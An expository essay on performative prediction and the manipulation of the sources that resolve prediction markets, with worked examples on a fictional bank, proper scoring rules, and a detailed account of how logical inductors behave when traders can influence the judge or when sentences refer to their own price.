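# Judges that predictors can influence: performative prediction and the manipulation of resolution sources

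## Predictions, judges and the ways a predictor can affect a verdict

A performative prediction is a prediction whose publication or use changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto other roads, and a warning that a bank will collapse can lead depositors to withdraw their money. Such predictions cause problems for any system that pays people for being right. The system needs a judge, which is whatever settles a bet or scores a prediction, whether a theorem prover, an event, a data source, a vote or a person. A predictor who can affect the judge can earn the payment without knowing more than anyone else.

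The problem is easiest to see in an example. Harbour Bank, a fictional bank, might fail before the end of the year, and some people want to know how likely that is.

### Prices as probabilities

One way to find out is to open a market in the claim "Harbour Bank will fail this year". A share pays $1 if the judge rules the claim true and nothing otherwise. Suppose a share costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of failure is 30% expects a share to return 30 cents on average, so she buys, while a trader who thinks it is 10% expects only 10 cents, so he sells. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the price settles where the two balance.

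Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, calculated that resting point. In their first model, each trader values money by its logarithm, a standard way to describe people who dislike risk. A trader with wealth y and belief q, facing a price π, buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) shares, with a negative number meaning a sale. If three traders have $100 each and beliefs of 10%, 20% and 30%, the market clears at 20 cents, the average belief. At that price, the trader at 30% buys 62.5 shares, the trader at 10% sells 62.5, and the trader at 20% doesn't trade. If the trader at 30% has $200 instead, the price settles at 22.5 cents, because the average is weighted by wealth.

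With other attitudes to risk, the price differs from the average belief, usually by about a percentage point or less if beliefs span a range of ten points. The economist Charles Manski had shown that the gap can be much larger. If traders are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own, a price of 33 cents means only that about a third of them believe the chance is higher than 33%. The average belief could then lie anywhere from about 11% to 56%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as an extreme case, and their calculations support this view for moderate spreads of opinion.

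### Calibration

A price may faithfully reflect beliefs that are inaccurate. The usual check is calibration, which means that events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) gives the example that about 62% of contracts trading at 62 cents should resolve "yes".

Le tested this on 353 million trades on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that the answer depends on the subject and the time left until resolution. Political prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponds to a probability of roughly 83%. Weather prices are too extreme in the last two days before resolution. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports prices on Kalshi are well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life and markedly less so near its end.

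Calibration alone is also a weak test. About 38% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in "yes", so a forecaster who had put 38% on every one would have been well calibrated without showing which contracts were more likely to end that way.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a single forecaster according to how close her forecast is to the verdict, without using a market. The squared-error score, or Brier score, is one of the most widely used. Let f be the forecast probability that Harbour Bank fails, and let y be 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives. The penalty is (f − y)².

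Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. If she reports 30%, she loses 0.49 when the bank fails and 0.09 when it survives, and her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 20% raises the expected penalty to 0.22, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. For any belief p, the expected penalty p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² rearranges to

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain f, so her report cannot change it. The first term is zero only when f = p. The squared-error score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability is best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

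### What the judge has to be like

That proviso matters because the algebra treats p as fixed while the forecaster varies f. The trader makes the same assumption when she buys at 20 cents because the chance is 30%. She assumes that her purchase won't change that chance.

In an early paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy (1956) stated the assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this wording and observes that most later work has kept the assumption, usually without mentioning it. Renooij's *Forecast Verification and the Uncertain Truth* points out that the Brier score and related scores also rely on the assumption that someone can observe the outcome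 with certainty. Together, these assumptions imply that the verdict matches what happened and would have been the same whatever anyone had predicted.

Calibration also depends on this assumption. Le had to count each contract as a "yes" or a "no" according to the recorded outcome, so a calibration figure measures how well prices agree with rulings. If the rulings move closer to the prices, the figure improves.

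### Three kinds of influence, and a fourth thing that resembles them

Suppose the rules of the Harbour Bank market name the banking regulator's list of failed banks as the resolution source, the record or body that decides the bet. Predictors can then affect the verdict in three ways.

The forecast may change the event, even if no trader wants it to. This is performative prediction in the strict sense. For example, the local newspaper prints the market price every morning, and one day the price is 60 cents. Frightened depositors withdraw their savings, and the bank closes because it cannot turn its loans into cash overnight.

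A bettor may change the event, which is outcome manipulation. A trader buys 50,000 shares at 20 cents, for $10,000, and then forges a letter that cuts the bank off from its lenders. The shares pay $50,000, so he profits if the forgery costs less than $40,000. The scheme works even if no depositor has heard of the market.

A bettor may instead change the ruling without changing the event, which is resolution manipulation. The trader bribes the clerk who keeps the regulator's list, or persuades the market's operator that a day's closure for a computer fault counts as a failure. The shares then pay $1 even though Harbour Bank has not failed.

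All of these differ from price manipulation, which is trading to move a market's price away from what the trader believes. Suppose a rival bank buys shares until the price reaches 60 cents, though its managers think the probability is about 20%. If depositors ignore the price and the regulator's list decides the bet, the verdict doesn't change, and the rival has overpaid for its shares. The trades change the verdict only if the event or the judge responds to the price.

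Some judges respond to the price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), a thesis on training language models to forecast, uses market prices as the best approximation to the true probabilities wherever it does not use the actual resolutions. Anyone who moves a price used this way also changes the standard against which forecasts are judged.

In their course notes *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt distinguish the information that a prediction spreads, as with the frightened depositors, from the incentives that a market creates, as with the forger. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, classify cases by what changes, regardless of who acts. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, which they call substantive sensitivity. Or she may teach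 as before but mark the same essay more generously, which they call interpretive sensitivity. The generous marker has no stake in the result and no plan to influence it, so a forecast can sway a ruling even when no bettor tries to.

The room for this depends on how the prediction is worded. A teacher has plenty if she predicts that "the pupil will succeed", but almost none if she predicts that "the pupil will answer at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly". Careful wording does not prevent harder exercises, forged letters or runs on banks, though.

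### Fixed points

A forecaster who knows that readers will react can try to allow for the reaction. What she is then looking for is a fixed point, a forecast that is accurate once its own effect on the outcome has been counted. (For a trained model the counterpart is performative stability: the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces.)

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that fits Harbour Bank well. A newspaper publishes a probability p of a bank run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

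f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the predictor publishes 30%, the chance of a run becomes 24.6%, because the figure reassures people more than it should. If it publishes 75%, the chance becomes 77.2%. The forecast and the resulting probability agree at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the product in the formula is zero. All three forecasts are therefore accurate, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another, though the depositors would surely have a preference.

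In other cases no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic in which the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. A forecast above one half guarantees few infections and a forecast of one half or less guarantees many, so any probability the forecaster publishes is wrong. She can avoid this problem by predicting many infections without distancing and few with it, which is accurate whatever the authorities do. Conditional forecasts work here because the forecast affects infections only through the decision on distancing.

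### The Last National Bank and the city of Nineveh

The best-known account of a forecast that makes itself true is also about a bank. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined the Last National Bank, a sound bank in 1932. One day, factory workers hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue at the tellers' windows. Their queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Merton insists that it would have survived for years without the rumour. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet's orbit.

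Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that evokes behaviour which makes it true. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks instead whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, because it is often unclear whether the belief was false before anyone acted on it. In a bank run, for example, the bank would have stayed sound if its depositors had believed it was. Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misread the order of causes. The depositors think they withdrew their money from a bank that was already failing, and they take its failure as confirmation.

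King and Mertens drop both conditions and require only that the outcome came about through the use of the prediction. On their account, the prophecy is self-fulfilling even if bad loans would have caused the bank to fail a month later.

In the story of Jonah, a prediction prevents the outcome it describes. The prophet announces that Nineveh will be overthrown in forty days. The people believe him, fast and repent, and God spares the city. Merton called this type the suicidal prophecy, though "self-defeating" is now the more common term. If Jonah had assigned a 100% probability to the city's destruction, he would have received a squared-error penalty of 1, the worst possible, even though his warning saved the city. The conditional prediction "Nineveh will fall unless it repents" would have been both useful and correct.

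### Errors without error signals

Jonah at least finds out that something went differently from what he announced. King and Mertens argue that a self-fulfilling forecast deprives people of this warning, and they illustrate this with three imaginary police captains. All three receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, but a software fault has made the predictions essentially random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places. The patrols record more crime there than they otherwise would have, so the predictions look good at the end of the month. The second captain rotates different officers through the predicted places without changing their number, sees no match between prediction and crime, and starts asking questions. The third captain sends officers away from the predicted places and also sees a mismatch, which is a warning that something is wrong.

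The example is a thought experiment, and King and Mertens concede that the first captain would see some wrong forecasts. Their argument depends only on her record making the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

Understanding the mechanism does not help much either. Doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma, the medical team withdraws life support because of the prognosis, and the patient dies. Even if everyone involved understands how the prognosis led to the death, the death cannot show whether the prognosis was right.

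A comparison with cases in which nobody acted on the forecast can show whether the forecast affected the outcome. King and Mertens mention controlled trials. For banks, Biggs points to economic historians who test whether a bank's earlier accounts and outside shocks predict its failure. When these don't predict it, the historians suspect a self-fulfilling run.

The score sheet contains no such comparison. In the newspaper example, a forecaster takes the same penalty of 0.01 for publishing 90% and seeing the bank fail as for publishing 10% and seeing it survive. The forger who ruins Harbour Bank and the man who bribes the clerk both make trading profits that look like foresight. A market whose judge the traders cannot influence at all is a useful standard for working out what good scores or profits still show when predictors can influence the judge. The logical inductor, a sequence of market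 prices on logical sentences, is such a market.

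## A logical inductor, whose traders cannot move its judge

Probability theory handles uncertainty about mathematical facts poorly. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A claim can't be less probable than one that implies it, so anyone who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Yet a sensible person who hasn't computed the digit would put the chance of φ at about 10%.

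*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with an imaginary market in mathematical claims. The market's prices serve as probabilities, and its judge is a growing list of proved sentences.

### Sentences, worlds and traders

"Logical Induction" defines a market as a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The price Pₙ(φ) of a share in the sentence φ on day n is a rational number between 0 and 1, and shares pay out as they do in the Harbour Bank market. Traders deal with a market maker who must buy and sell at the listed prices, so they do not have to find each other.

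The judge is the deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences in which each set contains the one before:

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a common set of axioms for the whole numbers. Dₙ then contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. In another example, mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs to an official database, and Dₙ is the contents of the database on day n.

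Most sentences are still open on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues represent the possible outcomes as worlds. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is consistent with Dₙ if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not", so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are. A consistent world can still make "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" both true until the process lists something that rules the combination out, so fewer worlds remain as the list grows.

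A trader is a sequence of strategies, one per day. Each strategy takes the prices up to and including that day's and outputs an order, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". At prices of 40 and 30 cents, that order costs 60 cents, and the strategy records the cash along with the shares. One simple trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, in a number of shares equal to the price gap in dollars. At prices of 40 and 45 cents, it trades a twentieth of a share each way and gains a quarter of a cent in every consistent world, whether or not φ is true.

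A trader's orders must change continuously with prices, so a tiny price movement cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

### Exploitation and the criterion

Pick a day n and a world W that is consistent with Dₙ. Add up all the trader's cash and shares from day 1 to day n, counting a share as $1 if its sentence is true in W and as nothing if it is false. Doing this for every day and every world still open on that day gives a set of possible net worths:

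{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }.

The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market always prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the list on day 10. On day 9 the trader could still be down $4.50, because the sentence is false in some open world. From day 10 on, it is true in every open world, so the trader is up $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader never risked losing more than $4.50.

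The definition counts possible gains, so a trader can exploit a market even if none of the sentences it holds shares in is ever settled. Suppose the process lists "φ or ψ" but never settles either part. A trader who bought ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

The price of a sentence that the judge never refutes cannot fall to zero either. If it did, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5, and so on, spending less than $1 in all, and some open world would always make every share worth $1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, calls this property non-dogmatism, meaning that a sentence's limiting price can be 1 only if the sentence is proved and 0 only if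 it is refuted.

A market meets the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is a logical inductor. The main theorem (Theorem 3.6.1 of the 2016 paper) is that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

### How the algorithm sets prices

The proof of the theorem is an algorithm. Start with a single trader who deals in a single sentence and, at price p, buys 0.6 − p shares, where a negative number means a sale. The algorithm looks for a price that stays put when the trader's order is added to it, with the result cut off at 0 and 1:

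p = max(0, min(1, p + order at p)).

Here p + (0.6 − p) is always 0.6, so the price is 60 cents, at which the trader orders nothing. If the trader always buys one share, the price goes to $1, where buying cannot make a profit. Adding a number of shares to a price works, though it is an odd operation, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit.

With many sentences, the algorithm needs a list of prices that adjusting for the traders' orders leaves unchanged. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists, because a continuous map from a cube to itself always leaves some point unchanged. Orders must therefore vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above, there is no price at which it stops trading. In practice, the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the orders on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world,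 which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

So far the algorithm can defeat one trader, and it has not used the judge at all. To defeat every efficiently computable trader, it puts each on a budget and then pools them. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and is down $6 in some world consistent with Dₙ. If today's order could lose another $8 in that world, the algorithm halves the order, because only $4 of the budget is left there. A trader that has used up its budget in a world consistent with Dₙ at the time stops trading for good.

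The judge affects prices only through these budgets. Once φ is on the list, no open world makes it false, so traders who buy φ cannot lose money and no budget limits their purchases. Traders who sell φ below $1 lose money in every open world and eventually run out of it, so the price rises.

The pool contains every efficiently computable trader at every whole-dollar budget. Trader number k joins on day k, and its orders with budget b are weighted by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If one member made unlimited gains, so would the pool, because the weighted losses of the others total at most $2. But the pool never gains as much as $1, so no member can exploit the market.

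These two figures also show how loose the protection is. The criterion requires only that there be a limit on gains, however large. Trader number 10 with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/32,768, so its gains stay below 3 × 32,768 = $98,304. For trader number 100 with the same budget, the limit is about 10³² dollars.

Each day therefore runs in this order:

1. The deductive process supplies Dₙ.
2. The algorithm scales each trader's strategy to its budget, using the worlds consistent with Dₙ.
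3. It combines the scaled strategies into the pool.
4. It searches for prices at which the pool gains almost nothing.

### Three guarantees

The theorems about how well these prices behave assume that the judge eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict some consistent theory, such as Peano arithmetic.

Limit coherence means that each sentence's price converges and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, theorems cost $1, refuted sentences cost nothing, and if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices.

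One could price every theorem at $1 in the limit simply by starting every sentence at zero and raising it to $1 when its proof arrives. But those prices would not be coherent, because a sentence that the theory never settles and its negation would both stay at zero, when their prices should add up to $1. The prices would also never rise before a proof arrived. A logical inductor's second guarantee is that it learns ahead of proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, no general proof of this exists, and running the program on input n takes 2ⁿ days. For each n, the claim that the program outputs one of these three numbers can be proved by running it, but for input 30 that would take about three million years. The logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. If that price were below 99 cents for claim after claim, a trader could keep buying those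 claims, waiting for their proofs and making at least a cent on each.

The same theorem covers any sequence of provable sentences that a fast program can generate, however long the proofs are. It gives no date by which the prices become accurate, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program could calculate such dates for all provable sentences. They also describe their algorithm as impractical.

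The third guarantee is calibration. Take a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down and the theory can decide, and look at those the market priced near 80 cents on their day. If the share of truths among them settles down, it settles near 80%, but it may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the parity of one very remote digit of π decides whether a whole block is true or false. A market that cannot predict the digits should price each sentence at about 50 cents. After a long block of truths, the share of truths so far is far above 50%, and after a longer block of falsehoods it is far below. The theorem then guarantees only that the share comes back close to 50% infinitely often.

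Here too, calibration means agreement with the judge, since a sentence counts as true when the theory proves it. For arithmetic, there is little reason to worry about the difference between what the theory proves and what is true.

### What the definitions assume about the judge

The deductive process depends only on the day number, not on prices, orders or holdings. A trader's only output is an order for shares, so the framework cannot describe a trader who forges a letter to ruin Harbour Bank or bribes the clerk who keeps the list of failed banks. The theorem also takes the process as given and then supplies prices to suit it.

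This is reasonable for a theorem prover, because no purchase of shares changes whether a sentence has a proof of at most 1,000 characters. The mathematicians with their database could read the prices and choose to work on whichever sentences are priced at 50 cents, which would change the order in which theorems arrive. But limit coherence is unaffected as long as the database eventually receives every theorem, because it depends on the full list and not on the order.

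The list also never shrinks, and the budgets depend on this. Suppose φ is on the list and a share of it costs 99 cents. A trader with a $1 budget may buy 10,000 shares, because φ is true in every open world. If the judge could withdraw φ the next day, worlds where φ is false would reopen, and the trader would be down $9,900 in them. The proof that no trader in the pool exceeds its budget would then fail.

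Finally, under the definition of exploitation, a trader's possible gains are calculated with the list held fixed. Testing whether a strategy would exploit the market means running it against the prices and rulings that actually occurred, without considering how the judge would have ruled if the strategy had been in use.

### Cameras as judges

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this machinery also works outside mathematics. It requires only basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them, and a process that asserts things about them over time. If the claims were about the bits in a webcam image, the market would learn to predict patterns in the feed. One market could also handle claims about both the camera and arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues left the development of this idea to later work.

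The shorter paper gives a reason to expect such learning to go well. If the axioms imply nothing about a sequence of bits, the limiting prices give every finite string of those bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal semimeasure gives it. The universal semimeasure is an idealised predictor that does as well as any computable one, up to a constant amount of error.

A live camera feed doesn't quite fit the definition, which requires a computable process, because nobody knows whether a program could generate the view from a street corner. But the algorithm only uses the list up to the current day, so it could presumably run on the camera's output.

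More importantly, people can now influence the judge. Suppose a camera films the door of Harbour Bank, and traders bet on whether a queue will appear in the picture at noon. One trader pays forty people to queue outside, while another tapes a photograph of a queue over the lens. Both actions add the same sentences about pixels to the list. The market's guarantees concern the pixels, so they hold equally well in both cases. If a screen outside the bank also shows the market price, the price itself may draw a queue, and the list then depends on the prices.

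How much of the theorem still holds varies with the timing of that dependence. The conclusions about the next three judges are inferences from the definitions and the algorithm, not theorems quoted from a paper.

### A judge that reacts to earlier prices

Suppose the judge decides what to add to the list on day n by applying a computable rule to the prices of days 1 to n − 1. The main theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes a process fixed in advance, and here the process depends on the prices. But the algorithm needs only D₁ to set the first day's prices. Those prices determine D₂, which is all it needs to set the second day's prices, and so on. The result is one computable list and one computable sequence of prices. The list satisfies the definition of a deductive process, and the prices are exactly those the algorithm would have computed from it. So the theorem seems to hold,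 and the market is a logical inductor relative to this judge.

The last phrase matters. Suppose there is an endless supply of banks, and a market trades a new claim each day, "bank n is insolvent". The next morning, a regulator rules on the claim by looking only at the market. He declares the bank insolvent if the claim cost more than 50 cents and sound otherwise.

Two opposite histories are then possible. In one, the regulator declares every bank insolvent. A logical inductor exists for that list of rulings, and because the rulings follow a simple pattern, its price for each day's claim approaches $1. The price may be 50 cents or less on a few early days, but we can raise those prices above 50 cents, because a market remains a logical inductor when its prices change on only finitely many days. Every price is then above 50 cents, so the regulator would have made these rulings. In the other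 history, he declares every bank sound, and by the same argument the prices approach zero.

Both markets meet the criterion, are calibrated, and learn to predict rulings before they are made. Yet their forecasts differ for every bank, and neither has used any information about a bank. The mathematics is also the same whether the regulator merely writes "insolvent" on a list or closes the bank and so makes the claim true.

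The criterion also doesn't rule out profits from influence. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if the regulator declares the bank unsound costs 45 cents, and the regulator declares the bank sound. The test for exploitation counts only a $450 loss for a strategy that buys 1,000 shares at that price. If someone had actually placed the order, the price might have risen above 50 cents and the ruling might have gone the other way, for a gain of up to $550.

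### A judge that reacts to the same day's price

The algorithm cannot set today's prices if the judge waits for them before completing today's list, Dₙ. It needs Dₙ to work out the budgets, the budgets to form the pool, and the pool to set the prices.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which settles this for the traders, does not apply to a judge that acts at a threshold. The theorem requires continuity, and traders' orders change smoothly with prices. But a sentence is either on the list or not, so such a judge makes the budgets jump.

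Suppose a contrary judge lists φ if it costs less than 50 cents today, and "not φ" otherwise. The pool consists of two traders, each with $1 left. One wants to buy ten shares of φ at any price, and the other wants to sell ten. Just below 50 cents, φ is on the list, so the buyer cannot lose and buys all ten. The seller could lose about $5, so the algorithm cuts the sale to about two shares, and the pool buys eight on balance. At 50 cents, "not φ" is on the list, so the algorithm limits the buyer instead, and the pool sells eight. The pool also buys at least eight shares at any lower price and sells at least eight at any higher one. At every price, it could therefore gain $4 or more in some world, so no price meets the algorithm's requirement that this gain be at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

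A compliant judge, who lists φ if its price is 50 cents or more and "not φ" if it is lower, causes the opposite difficulty. With the same two traders, prices of $1 and zero both work. In each case the judge's listing matches the price, the two orders cancel, and nobody gains. The algorithm would stop at whichever acceptable price its search reached first.

Delaying the ruling by a day removes the circularity, but the judge still reacts to earlier prices. The framework handles sentences about the market's own price in this way, since the process can list the true sentences about today's price after the algorithm has set it.

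### A judge led into contradiction

A judge that responds to pressure may reverse its decision. Suppose a trader persuades the regulator's clerk on Monday to list "Harbour Bank has failed by Monday", and on Friday the bank's owners persuade him to list its negation. The definition does not let the clerk remove sentences, so both stay on the list.

No world makes both a sentence and its negation true, so from Friday on no world is consistent with the list, and the set of possible net worths gains no new values. The values from before Friday have an upper bound, because each trader had placed only finitely many orders by then. So no trader exploits the market, whatever the prices are. Even a market that priced 1 + 1 = 2 at 3 cents forever would meet the criterion. The main theorem remains true, since any computable prices now satisfy the criterion. But the algorithm breaks down, because its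 budget formula takes the smallest value over all worlds consistent with the list, and there are none.

The contradiction has to appear in the logical form of the sentences. If the clerk lists "the bank is solvent" and "the bank is insolvent", some worlds still make both true, and the market keeps running. The last of these worlds is ruled out only when the list also contains "the bank is not both solvent and insolvent".

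Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs of the guarantees by assuming that the theory behind the judge is consistent, which few people doubt for Peano arithmetic. But a clerk who can be persuaded might issue contradictory rulings. Every world assigns one truth value to every sentence, so no world fits two contradictory rulings about Harbour Bank. A single such pair therefore removes the constraint on all the other prices too, including those of theorems.

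## Sentences whose truth depends on the market's own price

A verdict can depend on a price even when nobody can influence the judge. One example is the sentence "the market's price for this sentence today is below 80 cents". After the algorithm has set the day's prices, anyone can check the sentence by rerunning the market's program and reading the price. The deductive process then lists the sentence or its negation, as it does with the result of any other calculation. Traders cannot change how the sentence is checked, but their orders help set the price that determines whether it is true.

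A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself through a standard construction, Gödel's diagonal lemma, and it can describe the market because the market is a program. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one such sentence for each day. Each works much like the contrary judge, who lists a sentence only if its price is low, except that the ruling comes after the price is set, so the algorithm can run.

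### Why the price approaches 80 cents

If the sentence costs 70 cents, it is true, and anyone who bought a share gains 30 cents. If it costs 90 cents, it is false, and anyone who sold a share keeps the 90 cents. A market that repeatedly made either mistake would lose money to a simple trader.

One such trader buys nothing at 80 cents or above, a whole share at 79 cents or below, and a fraction of a share in between. It buys only true sentences, so it gains at least 20 cents on each whole share when the process lists the sentence. To limit its risk, it never holds more than one share whose sentence is still open. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, this trader's gains would grow without limit while it risked less than a dollar. A mirror-image trader sells above 80 cents. The same reasoning works for any margin, however small, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

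Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result paradox resistance. For any rational threshold p between 0 and 1, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to p. Their proof replaces the traders with two products. Let xₙ be the price on day n, and let Iₙ be a number that is 0 when the price is at least 0.8, 1 when it is below 0.8 − 1/n, and in between otherwise. Let tₙ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Then

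Iₙ × (1 − tₙ) = 0

on every day, because either the price is at least 0.8 and the first factor is zero, or the price is lower, the sentence is true and the second factor is zero. The theorem about learning ahead of proof has a version for combinations of sentences. It implies that the same product with the price in place of the truth value, Iₙ(1 − xₙ), approaches zero. But if the price were 0.75 or less on infinitely many days, the product would be at least 0.25 on all but the first few of them. For prices above the threshold, a matching product rules out 0.85 in the same way.

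### How often the sentences are true

Each sentence is true exactly when the price is below 80 cents, and convergence to 80 cents doesn't determine whether it is. If the price were always slightly below 80 cents, every sentence would be true, and a trader who bought one share a day without looking at the price would gain about 20 cents each time. If the price were always exactly 80 cents or slightly above, every sentence would be false, and a trader who sold one share a day would gain about 80 cents each time. Neither strategy makes money on average if 80% of the sentences are true, since 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80.

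Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the running share of true sentences keeps returning close to 80% but may never settle there, as is the case with calibration in general. They add that no efficient method can detect a bias in the price. To a fast trader, each day's price looks 80% likely to be just below the threshold and 20% likely to be at or just above it.

They compare this to a situation where a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability below 80% to this claim at 10 a.m. tomorrow". Growing confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and growing confident that it is false gives you a reason to believe it. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will report.

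### What continuity does

A trader who could read the price exactly would not have this problem, but the continuity rule excludes any trader that switches from buying at 79.9999 cents to selling at 80. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices.

In a simple example, one trader buys 100(0.8 − x) shares at each price x between 79 and 81 cents. If this is the only trader, the algorithm sets the price at exactly 80 cents, and the sentence is false. After a run of false sentences, a second trader starts selling half a share at any price. The two orders cancel at 79.5 cents, so the sentence is true and the second trader loses about 10 cents. Buying half a share instead would also have lost money, about 40 cents, because the orders would have cancelled at 80.5 cents and made the sentence false.

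If the first trader reacts a hundred times as sharply, the second trader's sale moves the price only to 79.995 cents. The algorithm receives the whole strategy before it sets the price, so however steep the reaction is, it can find a price on a finer scale than the trader can distinguish.

The 80% is therefore a reasonable probability only for someone with limited precision. Anyone with enough computing power to calculate the exact price afterwards can know for certain whether the sentence was true.

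The same blur affects how far the market trusts its own later prices. In general, a logical inductor's probability for a claim, given that it will later put the claim above 95%, is already at least about 95%. But take a sentence that is true exactly when Friday's price for it is below 50 cents. The market's probability on Monday should be close to zero given that Friday's price will be 50 cents or more, but about 50% given only that Friday's price will be extremely close to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues state their theorem on self-trust with gradual thresholds because it would be false with sharp ones.

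### A sentence that is true when it is expensive

The reversed sentence is true exactly when its own price that day is above 50 cents. At 70 cents it is true and buyers gain 30 cents, while at 30 cents it is false and sellers gain 30 cents, so trading for profit pushes the price away from the threshold. At $1 the sentence is true and pays $1, and at zero it is false and pays nothing, so either price makes itself correct.

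Adapting the paradox-resistance proof shows that, in the long run, the price must approach $1 on days when it is clearly above 50 cents and zero on days when it is clearly below. Otherwise, it must approach 50 cents. The algorithm can stop at any of these three prices if, for example, its only trader buys one share well above 50 cents, sells one well below, and changes gradually from selling to buying in between. It can stop at 50 cents because this trader orders nothing there, at $1 because buying cannot make a profit, and at zero because selling cannot.

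The criterion does not determine whether the prices approach $1 or zero, which can be proved from results in the logical induction paper. If the usual algorithm runs with a floor of 51 cents under the price of each day's reversed sentence, and the sentences refer to the prices after the floor is applied, then every one of these sentences is true, and a calculation can prove it. A logical inductor learns such patterns, so the algorithm's price for each day's sentence, before the floor is applied, approaches $1. The floor therefore changes prices on only finitely many days, and the market is still a logical inductor.

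If a ceiling of 49 cents replaces the floor, every sentence is false and the price approaches zero. By the same argument, this market is also a logical inductor. The two markets use the same deductive process and the same axioms of arithmetic, and in the long run both assign a probability close to 1 to the correct answer every day.

Many other price patterns are possible, because a fast program could decide which days get a floor and which get a ceiling. The prices could then encode a novel in binary, with a price near $1 for each 1 and near $0 for each 0, and no efficiently computable trader could exploit the market.

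With the plain algorithm, the outcome depends on which traders have money and which acceptable price the search reaches first. This would matter a great deal for a sentence about Harbour Bank if the bank's depositors were watching the price, but it hardly matters for the sentences here.

### Beliefs as decisions

Abram Demski, who works on the foundations of decision theory, argues that beliefs are a kind of decision when outcomes can depend on the beliefs themselves. He used ideas from Scott Garrabrant and others to set out fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which treats beliefs this way.

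In FixDT, a reasoner starts with a function b rather than a single probability. For each probability p that it might adopt, b(p) is the probability it thinks the event would then have. If its beliefs don't affect the event, b is constant. The reasoner must adopt a fixed point of b, meaning a p for which b(p) = p, because any other p would be wrong by the reasoner's own estimate once adopted. If there are several fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility. Demski requires b to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one.

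In the bank run example, the newspaper could accurately forecast 10%, 60% or 90%. If it followed FixDT and wanted the bank to survive, it would publish 10%.

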